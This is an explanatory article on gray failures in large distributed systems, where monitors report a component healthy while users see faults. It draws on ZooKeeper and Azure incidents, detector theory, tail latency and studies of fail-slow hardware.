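# Gray failures and differential observability in large distributed computing systems

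## How large systems decide whether a component is healthy

A gray failure is a fault that at least one user of a component experiences while the component's monitor reports that the component is healthy. Gray failures are mainly a problem in large distributed systems, which run on hundreds or thousands of networked machines. No person can watch that many machines, so software has to judge which are fit to use.

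ZooKeeper is an open-source program that other distributed systems use to agree on shared facts, such as which machine is in charge of a task. PagerDuty, a company that alerts engineers when their systems break, relied on ZooKeeper for many critical systems and saw it fail often over five months. *Debugging Distributed Systems* (Nadolny, 2016) traces one cause of those failures. *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) describes how the incident would have looked to an on-call engineer. Clients could read data, but their attempts to write or create records had been timing out for more than ten minutes. When the engineer sent the server ZooKeeper's built-in test message, "ruok", it replied "imok".

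The cause was a lock held by the ZooKeeper cluster's leader, which handles every change to the data while several followers keep copies. According to Apache ZooKeeper's *Network issues can cause cluster to hang due to near-deadlock*, the bug report that Nadolny filed, when the leader sends a copy of its data over the network, it locks each record while sending it so that nothing can change the record halfway through. If the receiving machine disappears from the network, Linux by default keeps trying to deliver the data for more than 15 minutes, and the sending thread (one of the tasks a program runs side by side) holds the lock all that time. The next request to change the record waits for the lock, and other changes pile up behind it. Meanwhile, a separate thread that isn't blocked keeps sending the leader's regular "I'm alive" messages. Followers elect a new leader only when those messages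 stop, so the cluster makes no progress until somebody kills the leader or the connection times out.

The simple fix was to copy the record while holding the lock, release the lock, and then send the copy. But the developers had left the same mistake in a neighboring piece of code, and a later report to Apache ZooKeeper describes the symptom as "requests time out, node status shows ok". Operators usually write up such an incident in a postmortem, an account of its timeline, causes and repairs.

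### Replicas, heartbeats and health checks

Any machine in a large service can break, so engineers keep several copies, or replicas, of each part. If the replicas only answer queries, a load balancer can spread requests over whichever of them are working. If they hold data that changes, they also have to agree on it. In ZooKeeper, a leader proposes each change to the followers and commits it once a quorum, the minimum number of members needed for a decision to count, has acknowledged it. Gilman (2015), in *The Discovery of Apache ZooKeeper’s Poison Packet*, notes that ZooKeeper requires a majority. A cluster of five can lose two servers and keep working, and if one of the two was the leader, the remaining three elect another.

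Large systems usually detect machine failures with heartbeats, short messages that each machine sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running. If no heartbeat arrives within a set period, called the timeout, the receiver stops waiting and the system transfers the silent machine's work to another machine. This transfer is called failover.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a fleet of machines, uses heartbeats to judge whether a machine is healthy. In the defaults recorded in Kubernetes' *KEP-589*, each machine sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds. After 40 seconds of silence, the controller stops giving the machine new work, and after five minutes it starts moving the existing work elsewhere. The 40-second limit is now 50 seconds, according to Kubernetes' *Node Status*.

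A heartbeat proves only that the sender can still send. Most services add health checks, small automatic tests that determine whether a component counts as working. Kubernetes runs such tests on each container, the package in which a program runs. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* explains that it can restart the container or stop sending it traffic, depending on the result. By default, according to Red Hat, Kubernetes checks every 10 seconds, allows one second for an answer, and acts after three failures in a row. A container that freezes completely will therefore stay in service for 21 to 31 seconds, depending on when in the cycle it froze.

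Engineers also have to choose what a health check tests. In *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing*, a guide for Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers, Haken separates shallow checks from deep ones. A shallow check tests the machine itself, such as whether its critical processes are running. A deep check also tests what the machine depends on, such as a database. Haken imagines a network fault that makes 20 percent of the database queries from one site time out. Every machine there still passes its shallow checks, so the load balancer keeps sending customers to them, and some of those customers get errors. Deep checks can catch this, but perhaps slowly. If each check fails independently one time in five, it takes about 155 checks on average to get three failures in a row, or 26 minutes at one check every 10 seconds.

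When a database has a brief fault, every machine that depends on it fails its deep check at once. If all of a load balancer's machines fail the check, the load balancer goes back to using all of them. But a system that automatically replaces unhealthy machines starts terminating healthy ones, and the service then has to wait for new machines to start, possibly for much longer than the database fault would have lasted. Haken advises using deep checks to direct traffic but never to trigger replacement.

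The reliability of a health check also depends on which part of the program answers it. *Health checking*, a guide to the practice, recommends that health checks use the same protocol as ordinary requests, because a separate pool of threads may keep answering "OK" when the process is unhealthy. The heartbeats of ZooKeeper's leader had this weakness.

### Slow or dead

A machine that has stopped sends no heartbeats, but the receiver cannot distinguish it from a running machine whose heartbeats are stuck in a congested network. In 1996, Chandra and Toueg studied this problem in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*. They considered asynchronous systems, which have no upper bound on how long a message or a step of computation may take. In such a system, no observer can be certain whether a machine has crashed or is only very slow.

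A rule that declares a machine dead after T seconds of silence can't always be right, however large T is. Message delay has no bound, so a message from a living machine may take T + 1 seconds to arrive. At T seconds, the observer has received nothing from either that machine or a dead one, so it must reach the same verdict on both and will be wrong about one of them. A rule that never declares a machine dead avoids false alarms but misses every crash.

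Chandra and Toueg accepted that failure detectors make mistakes and asked how good they need to be. They judged detectors by completeness, which means that the detector eventually suspects every process that crashes, and accuracy, which limits how often it suspects processes that have not crashed. In a scheme they outline, each process q regularly sends out the message "q-is-alive". If process p doesn't receive it in time, p puts q on a list of suspects. If the message then arrives, p takes q off the list and lengthens its timeout for q. In a truly asynchronous system, p can keep wrongly suspecting processes forever, but in many practical systems the timeouts soon grow long enough for the group to get its work done. In the algorithms that Chandra and Toueg built on such detectors, a detector that malfunctions constantly may keep the group from reaching a decision, but it cannot make two members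 decide differently.

By these definitions, the followers in the PagerDuty incident were correct not to suspect the leader, because both properties concern crashes and the leader had not crashed.

Choosing a timeout is a matter of judgment, and Lou and colleagues measured the consequences of different timeouts. They reproduced the ZooKeeper hang on a server with a small added test routine, which repeated some of the server's risky operations and raised an alarm when one took longer than the timeout. They tried the same timeouts on a second ZooKeeper fault, a leak that slowly used up the server's memory.

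| Timeout | Time to detect the hang | Time to detect the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.51 s | 61.65 s |
| 0.3 s | 0.61 s | 91.38 s |
| 0.5 s | 0.70 s | 110.32 s |
| 1 s | 1.32 s | missed |
| 4 s | 4.28 s | missed |
| 10 s | 12.09 s | missed |

With timeouts of a second or more, the leak exhausted the memory before any operation ran long enough to trip the alarm. The shortest timeout caught both faults soonest but raised six false alarms in five minutes. That rate may be bearable on one server, but a thousand servers would raise 20 false alarms every second. If each one set off a failover, the monitoring would do more damage than the faults. Lou and colleagues set the default timeout to four seconds and caught the leak by comparing each operation with its own recent average.

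Thresholds on other signals are also hard to set. *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) cites an AWS outage that began with a memory leak. AWS monitored memory use, but the monitor raised no alarm, and the company blamed "the difficulty in setting accurate alarms for a dynamic system".

### Averages, tails and retries

Latency, the time a request takes, varies a good deal even on healthy machines, and a service's average latency can look fine while some of its users wait a long time. Dean and Barroso (2013), in *The Tail at Scale*, consider a server that typically answers in 10 milliseconds but takes a full second for one request in 100. Its average latency is about 20 milliseconds. Engineers therefore also watch percentiles, such as the 99th-percentile latency, which is the time within which 99 percent of requests finish.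 The slow end of the range is called tail latency.

Slow responses matter more as a service grows, because a single user request may need answers from many servers at once. In Dean and Barroso's example, each server has a 1 percent chance of taking a second or more to respond. If a request needs 100 of these servers, the chance that all of them respond faster is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent, so the other 63 percent of users wait a second or more. In a real Google service of this type, the 99th-percentile latency was 10 milliseconds for one randomly chosen server and 140 milliseconds for all the servers to respond.

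Operators often state their targets, called service-level objectives, in percentiles. For example, 99.9 percent of a month's requests should succeed within 300 milliseconds. A service can meet this target even if all the slow requests come from one customer. AWS's *Gray failures* gives a similar example with averages. Three applications use the same system and see average latencies of 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds, and the system's alarm is set at 60. The first application's latency then rises to 70 milliseconds, a 40 percent increase that might well break the application, but the alarm doesn't go off because the overall average is still just under 60.

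A client that gets no answer in time can retry the request, often on a different replica. For slow answers, Dean and Barroso recommend sending a second copy of the request after a brief delay and taking whichever answer comes first. In a Google test that read 1,000 values spread over 100 servers, sending a second copy after 10 milliseconds cut the 99.9th-percentile latency from 1,800 milliseconds to 74, while adding 2 percent more requests.

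Retries can hide faults from monitoring. The client that ran into a fault often has the best evidence of it, but once a retry succeeds, the client usually has no need to report it. Huang and colleagues found that programmers tend to write components that handle errors in other components, by retrying or by falling back on a stored result, without reporting them.

### What redundancy needs

Engineers design systems around a fault model, a statement of what a broken component may do. In a crash failure, the component stops entirely, and in the strict fail-stop model, other components can also detect that it has stopped. In a fail-slow fault, the component works correctly but much more slowly than it should. In a partial failure, some of its functions break while others keep working. In a Byzantine fault, it may do anything, including sending different answers to different parties.

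Heartbeats and timeouts suit the crash model best. The PagerDuty leader's partial failure was not an isolated case. Lou and colleagues studied 100 partial failures in five widely used systems and found that in 48 of the failures some function was stuck, although the process could still send its heartbeats on time.

This matters because spare machines are useful only if something notices that the working one has failed. Huang and colleagues use a standard approximation:

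availability ≈ MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF is the mean time between failures, and MTTR is the mean time to repair, which in practice includes the time it takes to notice the failure. Suppose a component fails once every 1,000 hours and has a replica ready to take over. If failover takes a minute, the service is available 99.998 percent of the time. If the failure goes unnoticed for six hours, availability drops to 99.4 percent.

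Redundancy can also hide failures. A five-server cluster that has lost two servers gives the same answers as before, but one more crash will stop it unless someone replaces them first. Spares can deteriorate unnoticed until they are needed, which is why LibreTexts' *Wrapping Up Reliability*, part of a textbook on system design, advises against components that run only after a failure.

Drawing on experience at AWS, Brooker (2019) sets four conditions in *When Redundancy Actually Helps* for redundancy to improve availability. The added complexity must not reduce availability by more than the redundancy increases it, the system must be able to run with parts missing, and it must be able to return to full strength afterwards. The fourth condition is that the system can reliably tell its healthy components from its unhealthy ones. Otherwise, it may fail over from working machines to broken ones.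 Brooker thinks telling them apart is easy to get wrong, because a bad disk, a bad network card and bad software can be surprisingly hard to distinguish, and systems in different parts of the network often reach opposite results about which side is healthy.

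## When monitors and users disagree about a component's health

Brooker's warning that different parts of a system can reach opposite conclusions about health closely resembles the standard definition of gray failure. In *Gray Failure* (2017), Huang, Guo and colleagues described incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and argued that the worst ones tend to share a feature they called differential observability, which means that different parties reach different conclusions about whether the same system is working.

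### The model and its four combinations

One model of gray failure divides a system and its users into four parts. The system core does the main work, such as storing data or carrying network traffic. The observer collects evidence about the core's health, and the reactor acts on the observer's assessment, for example by restarting a component. The applications are whatever uses the system, such as a website, an analytics job, another system or a human operator. They have their own evidence of its health because they encounter its errors and slow responses. One program can be both observer and reactor, since the parts are roles rather than separate machines.

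Gray failure is one of four possible combinations of the observer's verdict and the applications', which Colyer's review, *Gray failure*, shows as a grid.

| | All applications find the system healthy | At least one application finds it unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer finds it healthy** | No fault, or a minor one that hasn't hurt anyone yet | Gray failure |
| **Observer finds it unhealthy** | Fault tolerance at work, or a false alarm | Crash or other plain failure |

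If neither the observer nor the applications detect a problem, the system may still contain a latent fault, such as a memory leak in its first hours. If both detect one, users suffer but repair can begin. When the observer detects a server crash but replicas take over before any user notices, the disagreement is harmless, and engineers design fault-tolerant systems to work this way. In a gray failure, the applications detect a problem that the observer misses. The reactor acts only on the observer's reports, so it does nothing while users suffer.

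### A switch that drops packets

Data centers connect their servers through layers of switches, and traffic between distant servers passes through one of several core switches in the top layer. If a core switch crashes, neighboring switches detect the failure and the routing protocols send traffic through the other core switches. Extra core switches therefore protect the network against crashes.

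In the first Azure case, a core switch stayed up but silently dropped packets at random. Its neighbors, the observers in this case, still registered it as working, so the routing protocols kept sending traffic through it. The lost packets had to be resent, and applications had delays or glitches.

How badly this hurts depends on the application. A simple web server that exchanges one message with one other server uses a single core switch, and its chance of meeting a bad one doesn't grow with the number of switches. A search engine sends each query to many servers and waits for all or nearly all of them. Suppose there are N core switches and each of a query's m messages takes one at random. One message misses a particular switch with probability (N − 1)/N, so the chance that at least one of the m messages crosses it is

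1 − ((N − 1)/N)^m

If a query must reach 20 servers and each path goes through one of 10 core switches at random, the query has an 88 percent chance of crossing any given switch. StorageMojo's *how high redundancy can hurt availability* (2017) uses 10 switches and 1,000 servers, which makes it practically certain that every query crosses every switch.

Now let p be the chance that any one switch is dropping packets, and n the number of switches that a request touches. If switches go bad independently, all n are good with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of meeting at least one bad switch is

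1 − (1 − p)^n

| Switches touched (n) | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% |

Adding core switches makes it less likely that crashes will stop all traffic, but more likely that a search query will pass through a switch that drops packets. Traffic stops completely only if all n core switches are down at once, which has probability p^n if each is down with probability p and they crash independently. At p = 1 percent, each added switch makes a complete stop a hundred times less likely.

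The formula gives the chance that a request crosses a bad switch, which isn't the same as the chance of a delay. A switch that drops one packet in a thousand usually won't delay a request that sends only three packets through it. The effect is strongest for requests that send many packets through every switch.

Demirbas objects in *Paper review. Gray Failure* that this is not a redundancy problem, because parts are redundant when any one of them will do, and the search engine needs all of its paths to work. That is a fair description of the search engine, but the same switches are redundant when one of them crashes. By Huang's account, the team that ran Azure's network added switches to raise availability, and at first it worked. The symptom appeared later, when other teams, such as Bing's, began moving onto the network with traffic that its designers hadn't necessarily planned for.

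Paper Trail's *Gray Failures*, a review by an engineer who has built failure detectors, raises another objection. The reviewer argues that more hardware means more faults, even if the system detects every one. The reviewer concedes that undetected faults may do more harm because they last longer, and the formula shows how much more. If a switch goes bad about once every 1,000 hours and nobody notices for 10 hours, p is about 1 percent, and a request that touches 100 such switches has a 63 percent chance of hitting a bad one. If the network removes the switch from use within 36 seconds, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent.

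The problem is worse in networks built for training machine learning models, where a single late flow can delay the whole cluster. In *SpraySense*, Krebs, Amir and colleagues (2026) explain that switches in these networks often spread the packets of a single flow over every available path to keep all the links busy, so any flow that could cross a faulty link probably will. They simulated a network with eight top-level switches in which one link lost 3 percent of its packets. Affected flows lost only 0.375 percent of their packets, but the 99th-percentile time for eight participants to combine their results rose by 14.7 percent.

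Spare components can also hide damage until most of them have failed. *SuperBench* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Azure clusters for AI work in which each switch has spare links. Customers notice nothing when the first spares break, but once more than half of a switch's spares are gone, some pairs of machines slow down under heavy traffic. Technicians can often end the incident by replacing one link, but then one more broken link is enough to cause another. In one cluster, the average time between a machine's incidents fell from 719 hours at the first incident to 152 at the twentieth. Part of that drop may be a selection effect, since only the least reliable machines reach a twentieth incident.

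### A virtual machine that nobody can log in to

Azure rents out virtual machines, several of which share one physical computer. A small program called the guest agent runs inside each virtual machine and sends heartbeats to a host agent on the physical computer. The host agent reports to a fabric controller, which manages many such computers. If a virtual machine crashes, its heartbeats stop, the host agent reports it dead, and the controller has it rebooted.

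In the second case, a virtual machine had severe network trouble but kept running. The guest agent's heartbeats reached the host agent through a local call inside the physical computer, so they never crossed the faulty network connection. The host agent reported the virtual machine as healthy, and the controller took no action, but the customer couldn't log in through SSH (a text-based remote login) or remote desktop.

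As with the ZooKeeper leader that answered "imok", the health signal bypassed the fault. Recovery began only after a user complained, which in incidents of this kind meant a long delay between the first harm and the repair.

### A storage node that keeps coming back

Azure's storage service keeps its data on machines called extent nodes. A stream manager decides which of them will receive each new piece of data, and it acts as both observer and reactor.

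In the third case, one node was running out of free space, and a bug kept the manager from noticing. The failure then unfolded in steps:

1. The manager listed the node as healthy, along with two others, and directed a write to all three.
2. The node crashed under the write, and the manager marked it as down.
3. The node rebooted and reported for work. It was still short of space, but the manager listed it as healthy again and sent it more data.
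4. The node crashed again, and the cycle repeated until the manager concluded that the node was beyond repair and removed it.
5. The remaining nodes had to make new copies of the data that the removed node had held. This used up their own free space, and more of them began to fail in the same way.

The end result was a cascading failure, in which each loss overloads the components that remain.

*Paper Trail*'s reviewer doubts that better detection would have helped. Removing a node puts more load on the others however accurate the diagnosis, so the reviewer sees the repair as the real mistake. This is largely right, though a better diagnosis would have allowed a different repair. If the manager had detected that the node was only short of space, it could have stopped sending it new data and kept reading the data already there. Instead, the manager did not act until it had classified the node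 as broken, and its only response then was to remove it. If the whole cluster was short of space, however, no repair to a single node would have saved it, and the operators needed more disks.

The case also shows how one fault can move between the four combinations. While the node was short of space, some customers' virtual machines got errors from storage that the manager classified as healthy, which is a gray failure. When the node crashed, the manager and the customers agreed that something was wrong. After the reboot they disagreed again, although the underlying fault had not changed. Removing the node restored agreement temporarily, but the disagreement returned and spread as other nodes filled up. It ended permanently only when the failure became too large to miss.

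Huang and colleagues describe a common path in which a latent fault grows into a gray failure and then into a complete one. A memory leak typically follows this path: at first the system has memory to spare, then its users notice it slowing down, and finally it crashes and the observer detects the failure. AWS, which uses the same model, says the order isn't fixed. A gray failure may become one that the observer detects, then one that fault tolerance masks, and then a gray failure again. A return to "healthy" status is therefore weak evidence that anyone has fixed the cause.

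### Rival definitions

When Huang and colleagues set out to define gray failure, practitioners already had several definitions of their own:

- a performance issue
- a problem that some people consider a failure and others don't, such as a network that loses 2 percent of its packets
- a "Heisenbug", which sometimes occurs and sometimes doesn't
- a system that is failing slowly, as with a memory leak
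- a growing number of brief errors that reduce a system's capacity while it manages to keep working

Most of these answers describe a symptom and leave out some of the cases. "A performance issue" fits the switch but not the virtual machine, which was unreachable, not slow. "Heisenbug" doesn't fit the ZooKeeper leader, which stayed stuck the whole time. The second answer comes closest to the 2017 definition, and its supporters added that a problem stops being a gray failure once everyone agrees it is a problem. Huang has said that the engineers he talked to seemed to favor this view.

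Papers still use the term "gray failure" differently. *MCCL* (2026), which deals with communication between the processors in large training clusters, treats "gray failures" and "fail-slow" hardware as synonyms. This excludes components that respond quickly but incorrectly, and includes slow ones that monitors have already caught. *MeshHeal* (2026) applies the term to networks of AI agents, where an agent suffers a gray failure if it still communicates and returns well-formed answers but has become worse at some of its tasks. Nobody can see directly whether an agent is healthy or degraded, so others must infer it from its output. Under this definition, a gray failure doesn't require observers to disagree about the agent's health.

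### Bad detectors and unclear requirements

At the workshop where Huang and colleagues presented their 2017 paper, Jeff Mogul of Google pointed out that gray failures have two sources. Some are extrinsic, meaning that a better detector would catch them, and others are intrinsic, because the service's requirements are hard to define and measure. The paper uses "intrinsic" slightly differently, for failures that no single component could detect because each observes only part of the system.

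The virtual machine case was mostly extrinsic. If the machine's heartbeats had traveled over the same network as the customer's login, they would have stopped, and the host agent would have detected the problem. The storage case was also extrinsic, because a bug kept the storage manager from detecting that a node was short of space.

Packet loss is harder to classify. Even if a better detector could measure a 2 percent loss rate exactly, someone would still have to decide whether that is a failure, and the answer would be different for a simple web server than for a search engine. Xiong and colleagues found the same difficulty with hardware. When they tested six common workloads on machines that had become slower, 21.5 percent of the machines were slow on only one workload, so whether such a machine is healthy depends on what its next customer runs.

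Mogul and Wilkes (2019), in *Nines are Not Enough*, call service-level objectives "insanely hard to specify" and show how much even a simple one leaves open. A cloud provider might promise that a virtual machine will be up 99.99 percent of the time. "Up" could mean that the provider has created the machine, that its operating system is running, or that it is reachable from the internet, in which case the parties also have to agree on how to test that. A virtual machine that nobody can log in to would still count as up under the second definition if its operating system was running.

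A provider that makes more detailed promises has to measure more things, which costs money and may intrude on customers' privacy, and customers don't want to deal with dozens of separate objectives. Some promises also depend on the customers themselves. For example, a provider can't guarantee a certain network speed to a customer whose own software is too slow to use it.

A system can fail to work even when every service in it meets its own objective. *Thinking about Availability in Large Service Infrastructures* (Mogul, Isaacs and Welch, 2017) describes a router at Google that falsely reported a lightly used link as completely full. Other services passed the report on to a program that limits how much traffic servers may send. The program tried to reduce the load on the link by slowing the servers down, but the reported figure never fell. Some servers were at risk of losing network access,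 although every service involved counted as available.

AWS describes a database fault much like the one Haken imagined, in which the monitors for the servers, the load balancer and the database each correctly report that their own component is healthy. The fault is visible only from the customer's application, which needs the servers and the database to reach each other.

### Specifications and curses

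Demirbas thinks the 2017 definition is needlessly complicated. He sees a gray failure as just a gap in the system's specification. He argues that if the designers had written down what healthy behavior is, they would have seen that their observers didn't check for it and would have added better ones. For example, a virtual machine should state what it expects from its storage and include a detector for when it doesn't get it. He also recommends that components report every fault they mask.

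Huang replied that a complete specification would settle the matter but is extremely difficult to write for a real system. Some behavior is acceptable only in certain contexts. A slow memory leak may be harmless in a program that restarts every night, and a 10-millisecond pause matters only to some users. The 2017 paper adds that a cloud provider can't reasonably track how each customer uses the system.

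The two positions differ less in practice than they appear to. Demirbas wants each application to state its own requirements and check them, which would put a set of observers on the users' side. Huang and colleagues also look for better evidence there.

*A Model of Actors and Grey Failures* (Bocchi, Lange and colleagues, 2022) takes a third approach and specifies the faults themselves. It models a system as a set of actors, which are programs that interact only by sending messages to each other's mailboxes. A function called a "curse", written Δ, makes each node and link healthy, down or slow at each time step. A node that goes down loses its mailbox and stops until it restarts, and a link that goes down loses the messages in transit. Slow nodes and links cause delays of a step or more. A curse can describe a node that fails for good at step 10, or one that works for 100 steps, fails for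 100 and starts again.

The actors can't see the curse. They know only which messages have reached them, and they use timeouts to decide when something has gone wrong. This reproduces the uncertainty of a real system, while the analyst knows exactly what is broken and when.

With this model, Bocchi and colleagues can define good behavior precisely. A system R is resilient to a curse Δ if

(R, Δ) ≈ (R, ↑)

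where ↑ is the curse that leaves everything healthy. The symbol ≈ means, roughly, that the two systems can always match each other in the messages they send or stand ready to receive, ignoring timing and who sent each message. In one of their examples, a consumer waits three steps for an item and gives up too early because of a link fault. Waiting four steps makes the system resilient to that curse, and so does retrying once or adding a second producer. A weaker property, n-recoverability, allows the system to misbehave for a while as long as it is back to its expected behavior at step n.

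The method can test a design before anyone builds it, but only against curses that someone has specified. The prototype tool checks one curse at a time, and Bocchi and colleagues are working on a way to cover infinitely many at once. The model has no condition for a node that answers promptly but incorrectly.

### Is it a weakness to define failure by the observer?

Under the 2017 definition, changing a monitor can change whether a gray failure has occurred. In AWS's example of three applications, an alarm set at 59 milliseconds instead of 60 would have made the same slowdown an ordinary detected failure. A monitor that always reported every component as unhealthy would eliminate gray failures but be useless. A low number of gray failures is therefore hard to interpret without the number of false alarms.

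Companies with the same faults but different monitors might report different shares of gray failures, which makes it hard to compare organizations or to say how common gray failures are. Huang and colleagues write that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, but they base this on their experience at Azure.

The definition also accepts applications' reports as given, so one complaint is enough to count as a gray failure, even if the application is at fault. In Azure, virtual machines run in one cluster and reach their disks in another over a network. When a virtual machine loses contact with its disk, it may crash, and the first cluster's monitor may then attribute the crash to the virtual machine's own software. Huang and colleagues saw teams blame each other over such incidents because nobody had clear evidence of the cause. The definition correctly identifies the disagreement between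 the observer and the application, but not which component to repair.

For operators, though, a definition that depends on the observer is mostly a strength. The reactor acts on the observer's assessment, so a fault that the observer misses will go unrepaired, however obvious it is to users. Operators can look for such faults by comparing the observer's records with the applications', without first agreeing on a full definition of "healthy". An absolute definition, like the hidden condition in *MeshHeal* or the curse in Bocchi and colleagues' model, suits an experiment in which researchers create the fault and therefore know the component's true condition. Xiong and colleagues did not have that knowledge of their production hardware, where the only sign of a defect is how a component performs.

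Comparing the monitor's results with the applications' experience fails when a storage system returns a wrong number and the application accepts it, because neither the monitor nor the application detects a fault. Taken literally, the definition of gray failure as a disagreement between them does not distinguish this case from a system with no fault. Defining gray failure by harm to applications, whether or not they detect it, would include this case, but then someone other than the monitor and the application has to find the error.

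## Hardware that slows down instead of stopping

Slow hardware is easier to notice than hardware that silently returns wrong answers, because somebody has to wait for it, but engineers can still take months to find the cause. A disk with a fail-slow fault returns the right data, so it passes any test that checks only the data, and its machine keeps sending heartbeats on time.

Engineers have given such faults several names. In 2001, Remzi and Andrea Arpaci-Dusseau proposed the "fail-stutter" model, which extends the fail-stop model to parts that work correctly but at reduced or erratic speed. In 2013, Do and colleagues studied how limping hardware, or "limpware", affected five distributed systems. In *Fail-Slow at Scale* (2018), Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues found that earlier papers each covered only about eight hardware cases on average, so they collected 114 reports from 14 institutions.

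### How a working part becomes slow

Hardware designers expect occasional errors and build in ways to correct them. Memory modules store extra bits from which a damaged value can be restored, disks repeat a failed read, and network software resends lost packets. Each correction takes time. If a normal operation takes time t, a correction adds r, and a fraction p of operations need one, the average time is

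t + p × r

Suppose an operation normally takes t = 0.1 milliseconds and recovering from an error adds r = 10 milliseconds. If one operation in a million has an error, the average time per operation is still about 0.1 milliseconds. If one in ten does, the average rises to 1.1 milliseconds, 11 times as long, although every answer is correct.

Solid-state drives (SSDs) slow down as they wear out. The controller reads a memory cell by comparing its charge with a set voltage. Worn cells hold their charge less well, so the first read may fail and the controller has to try other voltages. Gunawi and colleagues report up to four retries. If the data is still unreadable, the drive rebuilds it from other chips, which takes many more reads, and some of those may need retries too.

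Network connections are especially sensitive because TCP, the usual protocol, sends more slowly when packets go missing. In one report, a loss rate of 1 percent cut a connection from 1 gigabit per second to 150 megabits per second.

Processors lower their clock speed to prevent heat damage or when they get too little power. The cause is usually a fan, a power supply or a setting elsewhere, and rarely a defect in the processor itself.

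Some hardware slows down only in its usual surroundings, so testing it elsewhere may find nothing wrong. Some disks managed 100 megabytes per second in an office test but only 100 kilobytes per second in their racks, where faulty fans were shaking them. A vendor spent months failing to reproduce another slowdown at its sea-level test site because the hardware slowed down only at high altitude.

### Reports from 14 institutions

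The institutions in the 2018 study ran clusters of 100 to more than 10,000 machines. Their engineers and operators wrote free-text accounts of incidents they remembered from 2000 to 2018. Each institution reported a given root cause only once, however often it had occurred. Gunawi and colleagues left out expected slowdowns, such as the delay when a disk reads from scattered locations.

Some reports named more than one root cause, so the total comes to 125.

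| Root cause | SSD | Disk | Memory | Network | Processor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device error or wear | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 45 |
| Firmware (built-in software) | 7 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 21 |
| Environment | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Temperature | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Configuration | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Power | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Unknown | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

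Environment, temperature, configuration and power account for 50 of the 125 causes. In such cases, replacing the slow part may not help.

Other kinds of fault often made hardware slow. At one site, each group of four machines shared two power supplies. When one supply died, the other couldn't power all four machines at full speed, so their processors dropped to half speed. The operators took days to find the cause because they couldn't see the state of the power supplies. Partial faults can also slow hardware. When chips inside an SSD die, the drive has less spare space and must spend more time clearing out old data. The chain of causes can also be long. In one case, a fan stopped, the other fans sped up to compensate, and their vibration slowed the disks.

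Engineers took minutes to find the faulty part in 1 percent of cases, hours in 10 percent, days in 11 percent, weeks in 18 percent and months in 23 percent. The time is unknown for the other 37 percent. About two thirds of the cases with a known time took weeks or months. In one case that was hard to diagnose, an operator rocking in an office chair next to a storage cluster kept knocking drives out of their slots.

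These times probably overstate how long a typical case takes, since people remember the worst incidents best. The reports also can't show how common fail-slow faults are. *IASO* (Panda, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2019) reports 232 incidents in seven months across 39,000 machines that the company Nutanix had deployed at customers' sites, or about one per 100 machines per year.

### How one slow part stalls a cluster

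A slow component can hold up healthy machines. In Hadoop, a system that splits large computations into tasks, each machine has a fixed number of task slots. Suppose a cluster has 100 slots and starts 10 tasks a second, each lasting five seconds, so about 50 slots are busy at any time. Then a network card becomes so slow that the 1% of tasks that depend on it take 5,000 seconds each. These tasks pile up at one every 10 seconds and fill the 50 spare slots in a little over eight minutes. New jobs then have to wait, although most machines are healthy and have little to do.

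In a real case reported by Gunawi and colleagues, a network card whose speed fell from 1 gigabit to 1 kilobit per second slowed a whole cluster of 100 machines. In an experiment from their earlier work on limping hardware, a 30-machine cluster slowed from 170 jobs an hour to one job an hour within four hours.

When a Hadoop task falls behind the others in its job, the system starts a second copy elsewhere. But if the slow card is in a machine that supplies data to every task in the job, all the tasks slow down together and none stands out. Hadoop could find the card if each task reported the speed of each of its data transfers instead of only its overall progress.

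Queues and locks spread the damage in other systems. A memory card running at a quarter of its normal speed caused a backlog in one database, which then ran out of memory and crashed. In another system, a machine with very slow memory held up access to a shared index, and clients made the congestion worse by retrying.

### Comparing a part with its peers

A fixed latency threshold is a poor way to detect failing hardware because healthy hardware also slows down when it is busy. In *Perseus*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried one on drives at Alibaba, and a threshold of 45 microseconds flagged a healthy SSD whenever its traffic surged. If several machines are doing the same work, a monitor can instead look for one that is slower than the others.

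IASO, the system that Panda and colleagues built, does this by having copies of the same service score one another:

1. Every five seconds, each copy works out the ratio of timeouts to responses for each of its peers.
2. It updates each peer's score, which runs from 1 (healthy) to 100. With no timeouts, the score falls by about four points, so a peer needs two minutes without a timeout to get from 100 back to 1. With timeouts, the score rises by a percentage that depends on the ratio. A score of 32 becomes 35.2 if the ratio is 1 percent, and doubles to 64 if it is 10 percent or more.
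3. A central server collects the scores and takes the 30th percentile for each copy over the past 10 minutes. This figure is high only if about 70 percent of the scores were high, which filters out brief trouble.
4. Every minute, the server groups copies with similar figures and marks at most one outlier.
5. By default, IASO restarts the marked copy, removes it from any leading role and alerts an engineer.

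Panda and colleagues confirmed nine false alarms alongside the 232 real incidents. In another 41 cases, the problem had disappeared by the time an engineer looked. About 96 percent of IASO's alarms were correct if those 41 are excluded, and 82 percent if they all count as false. Nobody recorded missed faults systematically, so the share of slow machines that IASO caught is unknown. Nutanix had more than 25 complete outages from slow parts before it introduced IASO, and two afterwards. IASO isolates a slow machine in about 10 minutes, but fully resolving an incident typically took days.

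Peer comparison works only when peers can observe one another. In ZooKeeper, followers exchange data only with the leader, so if the leader's network card is slow, every follower gets slow service and no single machine looks unusual. Panda and colleagues therefore added a background test in which each server regularly contacts up to seven random peers and has each one write to disk.

Alibaba needed to find individual slow drives, and couldn't change its customers' software to count timeouts. Lu and colleagues first flagged any drive that took more than twice as long to respond as the median drive in its machine for most of a five-minute period. Engineers spent two hours tuning this rule for a cluster of about 300 machines, but the settings failed on another cluster that had the same drive models and ran the same service.

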